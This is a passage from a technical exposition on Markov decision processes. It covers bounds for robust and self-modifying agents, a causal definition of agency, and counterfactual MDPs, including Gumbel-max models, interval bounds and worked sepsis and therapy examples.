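where A is the number of actions. With four states, five actions and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a gain below 0.1 takes about 3.2 million deployments.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that all the transition models lie within a distance ε_P of some reference model and can vary freely within that range. A similar algorithm then reduces the gap to γε_P/(1−γ)³. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this is 9, where the largest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is very weak unless the range is tiny.

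Mandal describes a gap proportional to ε_P as unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners that have observed at most K/(24ε_P²) runs, where K is the number of actions. The two-step example does give a gap that no amount of data can remove, but with a milder difference between its two worlds, that gap is proportional to ε_P², or about 0.0002 for the same numbers.

### Agents that choose their next policy

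An agent may also be able to change its own policy directly, for instance by rewriting its program. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, model this by having each action specify both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will use at the next step. Changing the policy does not alter how the world responds to what the agent does.

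Earlier work had shown that this ability does no harm to a perfectly rational agent, which would never choose a successor that does worse by its current goals. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if the agent makes small mistakes. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the value of its chosen action, including the choice of successor, is within ε of the best available. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, is at most

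min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ).

The first term follows from discounting, which reduces a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1)δ when measured from the start. An ε-optimiser loses at most ε by that measure, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most any agent can lose.

| Step t | Largest expected loss (ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

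For example, the agent could choose a successor that acts perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing afterwards. Discounted to the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096, which is within the permitted error. Tětek and colleagues showed that the worst case comes within a factor of γ of the bound.

Errors in a perfect optimiser's knowledge don't compound in this way. If its estimate of each reward is off by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 at any step, and if its predictions are off by 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. It keeps judging successors by the same nearly correct knowledge, so it doesn't choose one that looks worse.

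The exponential bound is more worrying if the designer cares equally about all times and uses discounting only to make planning easier, because the later losses then count in full. If later rewards really matter less, the total loss is still only ε. The result describes a worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody corrects it. It doesn't show that ordinary mistakes would tend to produce such successors.

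### Agents as systems that would adapt

In performative problems, the world depends on the policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes using the opposite dependence to define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse is on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and it slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the ice reversed the mouse's direction three times out of four, these two probabilities would swap. A mouse that had time to learn this would start to go left, which is evidence that it goes right to reach the cheese. A rock that happens to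 block a pipe gives no such evidence of a goal, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

The test requires changing the transition probabilities in a way the system can learn about, then checking whether its policy changes. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

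Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat would keep switching a heater in the same way even if someone converted the heater into a cooler, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the device had been a cooler. Similarly, a training process that produces policies counts as an agent, but a trained policy that no longer learns generally doesn't.

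Whether an experiment detects adaptation also depends on which changes it tests. A robot that plans perfectly would go round whether the door was shut or open to 0.2, so an experiment limited to that range would show no adaptation. The Q-learning robot whose safety system blocks "down" would adapt to a change in the door, but not to a change in how often the safety system intervenes.

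## What would have happened: counterfactuals about an observed run

Suppose a robot pushes gently at a door and fails to get through, and someone then asks whether a hard push would have worked. The door and the transition model stay the same in this question. But the failure is evidence about the conditions at that moment, so the chance that a hard push would have worked then may differ from the chance that one will work tomorrow.

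In the causal sense of the term, a counterfactual MDP models what would have happened over a whole recorded run if different actions had been taken. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original MDP and starts in the run's initial state. Its transition probabilities at each step are conditioned on what happened at that step of the run, so they change from step to step.

### Separating the mechanism from the noise

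To define these probabilities, one writes the MDP as a structural causal model (SCM):

S_(t+1) = f(S_t, A_t, U_t).

The noise U_t stands for everything besides the state and action that affects the outcome, such as a draught or a sticky hinge. Given the state, action and noise, the function f determines the next state. Each step has its own independent noise, and averaging over it must reproduce the original transition probabilities.

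Answering a "what if" question then takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Work out from the observed transition which values of the noise are still possible, and how probable each one is.
2. Replace the action, and the state if necessary, with the one in question.
3. Use f to find the next state, with the inferred noise instead of fresh noise.

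If the imagined robot repeats the recorded action in the recorded state, it is certain to get the recorded result. For example, a gentle push that failed would have failed again, even though gentle pushes often succeed.

### One MDP, many answers

Suppose a gentle push, action a, succeeds with probability 0.6 and a hard push, action b, with probability 0.8. At any moment, the noise determines whether each push would work, so there are four possibilities. The table shows three ways of assigning probabilities to these possibilities that all fit the MDP.

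| What would work | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pushes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| only the gentle push | 0 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| only the hard push | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Chance that b would have worked, given that a failed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The gentle push failed, which leaves only the third and fourth rows. Together they have probability 0.4, and the answer is the third row's share of that probability, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The first column would be right if force were all that mattered, so that a hard push worked whenever a gentle one did. The last could be right if the latch sometimes jammed under a hard push, but only when a gentle push would have worked.

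Experiments can't distinguish between the columns, because the robot can't make both pushes at the same moment. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore describes the choice between them as arbitrary and unfalsifiable. The paper separates this choice from the part of the model that experiments can test, so an analyst can change the choice without re-estimating that part.

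With more outcomes, two models with the same transition probabilities can disagree completely about what would have happened. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes. The outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A model can generate outcomes by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths for each action and picking one random point for both. If outcome 2 occurred and the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would certainly have led to outcome 3. If the last two segments are swapped for both actions, it would certainly have led to outcome 4.

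### The Gumbel-max model

Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of the observed outcome, 2, unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action could have led to another outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here the factors for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so only outcomes 2 and 4 remain possible.

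This condition alone doesn't always give a single answer, so Oberst and Sontag chose a particular model that satisfies it. In the Gumbel-max model, every possible next state s' gets a score,

log P(s'|s,a) + G_(s'),

and the state with the highest score occurs. Each noise term G_(s') is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, obtained as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. These scores reproduce the transition probabilities of any MDP with finitely many states.

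To answer a question about the past, we keep the noise and change only the log probabilities. For the door, let D be the noise for success minus the noise for failure. A gentle push works if D is above log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and a hard push works if D is above log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Because the gentle push failed, D must have been below −0.41, which has probability 0.4. The hard push would have worked if D was between the two thresholds, which has probability 0.2. The probability that the hard push would have worked, given that the gentle push failed, is therefore 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. In the example with four outcomes, the same model gives outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

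In larger problems, one usually estimates these probabilities by sampling. The simplest method draws random noise values and discards those that would not have produced the observed transition.

Oberst and Sontag proved that with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies that the action with the higher chance of success works whenever the other one does. This is the "most overlap" column. The assumption is reasonable for pushes of different strength, but less reasonable for two drugs that work in different ways, because a patient might respond only to the weaker one.

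### Finding the patients to look at again

Oberst and Sontag used the model to check a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their simulator tracks four vital signs and offers three treatments. A patient is discharged when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more are abnormal at once. They simulated 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, estimated an MDP from the remaining data, and computed a new policy from it.

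Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although the new policy was much worse. The average over counterfactual runs was also too optimistic, because it relied on the same faulty MDP. The individual runs were more useful. About a tenth of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor with the full records could have spotted this mistake.

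The average counterfactual result can't show whether the causal model is right. Oberst and Sontag proved that this average, taken over all the runs that might have been observed, equals the policy's ordinary expected reward. In the door example, the "most overlap" and "least overlap" models differ only in their results for individual runs. Under the "most overlap" model, a hard push would have worked after every gentle success and half of the failures, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "least overlap" model, it would have worked after two thirds of the successes and all of the failures, which gives 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

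### A better run with only a few changes

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) look for changes to at most k actions that would have improved a recorded run. They build the counterfactual MDP with the Gumbel-max model and add the number of changes made so far to the state, because it determines how many more are allowed.

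The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s,r,c) be the best average reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. At each step there are two options:

- Take the recorded action and continue with c changes left.
- Take another action and continue with c − 1 changes left.

The algorithm computes the value of each option from the counterfactual probabilities for that step and keeps the better one. With n states, m actions, T steps and a limit of k changes, the running time grows in proportion to n²mTk. Every imagined run stays within this limit, but the policy is best only on average.

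Suppose the robot pushed gently three times and got through on the third push. Every push has a reward of −1, and staying in the goal cell G has a reward of 0, so the total was −3. If hard pushes have the same reward as gentle ones, the best averages without discounting are:

| Changes allowed | Best average total |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −1.75 |

Changing only one action brings no benefit. A hard push at the start would have got the robot through with probability 0.5, but it would then have had to repeat the other two recorded actions, pushing at the door from inside G, because replacing a push with "stay" counts as another change. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) make the general objection in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that repeating the recorded action may no longer make sense once the imagined run has reached a different state.

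Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states, ten actions and 20 steps. The recorded policy took the best action 95 per cent of the time. Allowing more changes led to greater improvement, and the relative improvement was larger when the outcomes were more uncertain. But greater uncertainty also increased the number of different action sequences that the algorithm's policy could recommend, which makes the result harder to present to a person.

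Tsirtsis and colleagues then used records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 themes for the weekly session. With three changes allowed, the average outcome improved by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients. They conclude that most therapists' choices were close to optimal.

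For one patient, the average improvement was 9.5 per cent. The algorithm mostly recommended replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the patient's condition began to worsen. A clinical psychologist found this sensible because restructuring thoughts is difficult for severely depressed patients. The psychologist's opinion supports the recommendation as general advice, but not the claim that this patient would have done better. The data are also thin, with fewer than 1,460 sessions to estimate the effects of 55 combinations of severity and theme.

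### When the recorded run stops mattering

An imagined run can differ so much from the recorded one that the record no longer affects its probabilities. Suppose the recorded robot keeps pushing at the door from cell A, so its next state is always A or G. An imagined robot goes round the door instead and soon reaches cell B, where the floor is slippery. Moving down leads to C with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in B. In the Gumbel-max model, each next state has its own noise. The failed pushes give information about the noise for A and G but not for B and C, so the probability of reaching C remains 0.9.

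Kazemi and colleagues prove that once the recorded and imagined state-action pairs have no possible next state in common, the model gives a general forecast instead of an answer about the observed run. Anyone who reads the result as "this patient would have recovered" may be relying on probabilities that don't depend on the patient's record.

The remedy is to restrict how far the imagined run may depart from the recorded one. The recorded run has one-step influence on an imagined state and action if that pair shares a possible next state with the recorded pair. It has k-step influence if some path of k steps from the imagined pair leads back to a point with one-step influence. When fewer than k steps remain in the run, the condition counts as met. The algorithm searches backwards from the states the recorded actions could have reached, keeps the states that can reach them within k steps,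 and removes every action that might lead outside this set. It then finds the best policy using the remaining states and actions, and can also limit the number of changed actions.

In the recorded run on a four-by-four grid, the robot fell into a dangerous cell after three steps. For k up to 6, the restriction allowed no improvement because every permitted path led back to danger. With k = 7, the robot could reach the goal and achieve the same value as without the restriction. In the sepsis simulator, k = 3 was enough for a patient whose treatment had been only suboptimal, but a patient who died needed a much larger k.

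The restriction also makes the problem smaller. In an epidemic model, the full counterfactual MDP had 19,355 states, and the restricted one had 157 for k = 6.

But the epidemic example also shows a disadvantage of the restriction. Ten people, one of them infected, went through seven steps without any vaccinations. The best response was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which ends the epidemic in this model, but that option became available only when the restriction was lifted completely. A health official would want to know about it, even though it is general advice that does not depend on how this outbreak developed.

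Kazemi, Lally and colleagues note in the published version of *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that this loss of influence is specific to the Gumbel-max model. In other causal models, a draught that holds the door shut could also affect the robot's movements in B.

### Bounds that cover every causal model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of each transition over all the causal models that fit the MDP, instead of choosing one model.

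The analysis starts from a general form in which each value of the noise is a complete list of where every action would lead from every state. The four rows of the door table are such lists for one state and two actions. Linear programming can find the bounds, with the probabilities of the lists as the unknowns. But the number of lists grows very quickly. The two-by-two grid has four states and five actions, so it has 4²⁰ lists, or about 1.1 trillion.

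Lally and colleagues prove that the solution always reduces to short formulas. Let q be the original probability of the transition that occurred, and p the original probability of the imagined one. If the two state-action pairs share no possible next state, the bounds are

max(0, (p − (1 − q))/q) and min(1, p/q).

Without further assumptions, the same formulas apply to any two different pairs. For the door, q is the 0.4 chance that a gentle push fails and p is the 0.8 chance that a hard push succeeds, so the formulas give 0.5 and 1. For the slippery floor, p is 0.9, so after a failed gentle push the chance of reaching C could be anything from 0.75 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.9, which is only one of the values in that range.

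The imagined run takes just one action at each step, so the formulas involve only two state-action pairs. They depend only on how that action relates to the recorded one. The choice of causal model is therefore rectangular, and this problem avoids the difficulty that a shared door parameter creates.

Without further assumptions, the bounds are often as wide as 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues narrow them with stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, an observed outcome never becomes less likely under another action, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't never becomes more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate the second part. In one example, two states could have occurred but didn't, and their original probabilities from the imagined state are 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, while the new condition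 leaves them unchanged.

With both assumptions, the answer for the hard push lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Gumbel-max gives 0.5, and treating the two pushes as independent gives 0.8. The range remains this wide because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred. The original condition applies to every outcome that might have occurred, and for the door this leaves only 0.5.

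### Planning in the interval counterfactual MDP

The bounds for all steps form an interval counterfactual MDP. Pessimistic value iteration finds the policy with the best guaranteed reward in this MDP. Lally and colleagues compared this policy with the Gumbel-max policy on two versions of the grid, the sepsis simulator and two other navigation problems. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version of the grid and 0.4 in the other. The table gives each policy's expected reward under the least favourable causal model, averaged over 100 recorded runs.

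| Problem | Average width of the bounds | Worst case, interval policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | Seconds to build, interval | Seconds to build, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 0.9 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 | 0.26 | 56 |
| Grid, 0.4 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 | 0.34 | 55 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 | 688 | 2,940 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 37 | 3 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | −99 | −221 | 7.0 | 74 |

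The interval policy maximises the worst-case reward, so it could not have done worse in this comparison, but the gap is large in the sepsis problem and Frozen Lake, where relying on the Gumbel-max model loses almost all of the reward that the interval policy guarantees. The interval method is also 4 to 251 times as fast because it uses formulas instead of sampling.

The interval policy does not always have the higher average reward. For one sepsis patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy did, although neither policy reliably improved on the recorded run. In the more random grid, the interval policy often kept to the recorded actions because no change was guaranteed to help.

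Lally and colleagues also state that the interval policy's lowest total reward over sampled runs was never below the Gumbel-max policy's. One entry in their results contradicts this, with −5,980 for the interval policy and 8,000 for the Gumbel-max policy in a sepsis case. The 8,000 is probably missing a minus sign, since they describe the interval policy's worst run as better in that case.

### Estimated probabilities and the fewest changes

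All of this assumes that the original transition probabilities are known exactly. If each push's success rate is uncertain by 0.1, so that a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.7 and 0.9, the range for the hard push widens from 0.5–0.8 to 0–0.9. The lower bound is zero because both pushes might have a success rate of 0.7, in which case stability implies that a hard push would have failed whenever a gentle one did.

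In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended their formulas to such cases. They estimate an interval for each transition probability from data and derive counterfactual bounds that hold with the same confidence level. Some lower bounds are looser than necessary because computing the exact ones would require a separate optimisation.

The experiment in the less random grid estimated the value of a good policy from runs of a worse one. The true value was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 simulated runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with the exact transition probabilities, the bounds were 249 and 387. More data cannot close this gap, because it comes from not knowing the causal model.

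The extended method also finds the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward. In one recorded run, the robot walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most imagined runs, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60 per cent reached the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so someone relying on it might believe that one different decision would have been enough when it might not have been.

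### Hidden causes and pure chance

Structural causal models treat all randomness as hidden facts that would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. Some randomness may not be like this. If a random number generator determines whether a push succeeds, and each kind of push triggers its own draw, the failure of a gentle push does not indicate whether a hard push would have succeeded.

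*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows for both sources. If there are no hidden causes, the record fixes only the result of the recorded action in the recorded state, and all other outcomes keep their original probabilities. The hard push would then have worked with probability 0.8.

A hidden cause, such as a patient's undiagnosed diabetes, may also affect the whole run. The number Δ is the largest factor by which it can multiply or divide the odds of any transition. The odds of success for a hard push are 4 to 1, so with Δ = 2 they could be anywhere between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, a probability between 0.67 and 0.89. Since nobody can measure Δ directly, Lally and colleagues estimate it by hiding each observed variable in turn and measuring how much the transition probabilities change. This assumes that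 no hidden cause is stronger than the strongest observed one.

They tested the method on the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden, using ten recorded runs of diabetic patients and ten of non-diabetic patients. The new policies improved the discounted reward by an average of 7.4 for the diabetic patients and 5.0 for the others, where each step's reward ranges from −10 to 10. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 7.4, so the test is only a first indication that the method works.

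### Judging a run and choosing a world

Silva's counterfactual MDP, the problem of choosing better transition probabilities when changing them carries a penalty, doesn't require any of these causal assumptions. Suppose the door is open to 0.6 and could be opened to 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the value of pushing would rise from −1.56 to −1.22, so the change is worth making if the penalty is less than 0.34. The two transition models are enough to work this out, and the robot can test the result by using the wider door.

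Suppose the robot has failed to get through the door at 0.6, and we ask whether that push would have succeeded at 0.8. The numbers are the same as for the gentle and hard push, so the probability that it would have can again be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Two people could disagree about this push even if they agreed on everything that experiments could reveal about the door.

The best action in hindsight can also be a poor choice next time. If a hard push worked with probability only 0.5, the gentle push would still be the better choice in the next run. But in a replay of the gentle push that failed, the same push would certainly fail again, so a hard push could do no worse. A policy that is optimal in a counterfactual MDP is therefore useful for explaining a past run or assigning responsibility for it, but improving the next run requires planning with the original transition probabilities.
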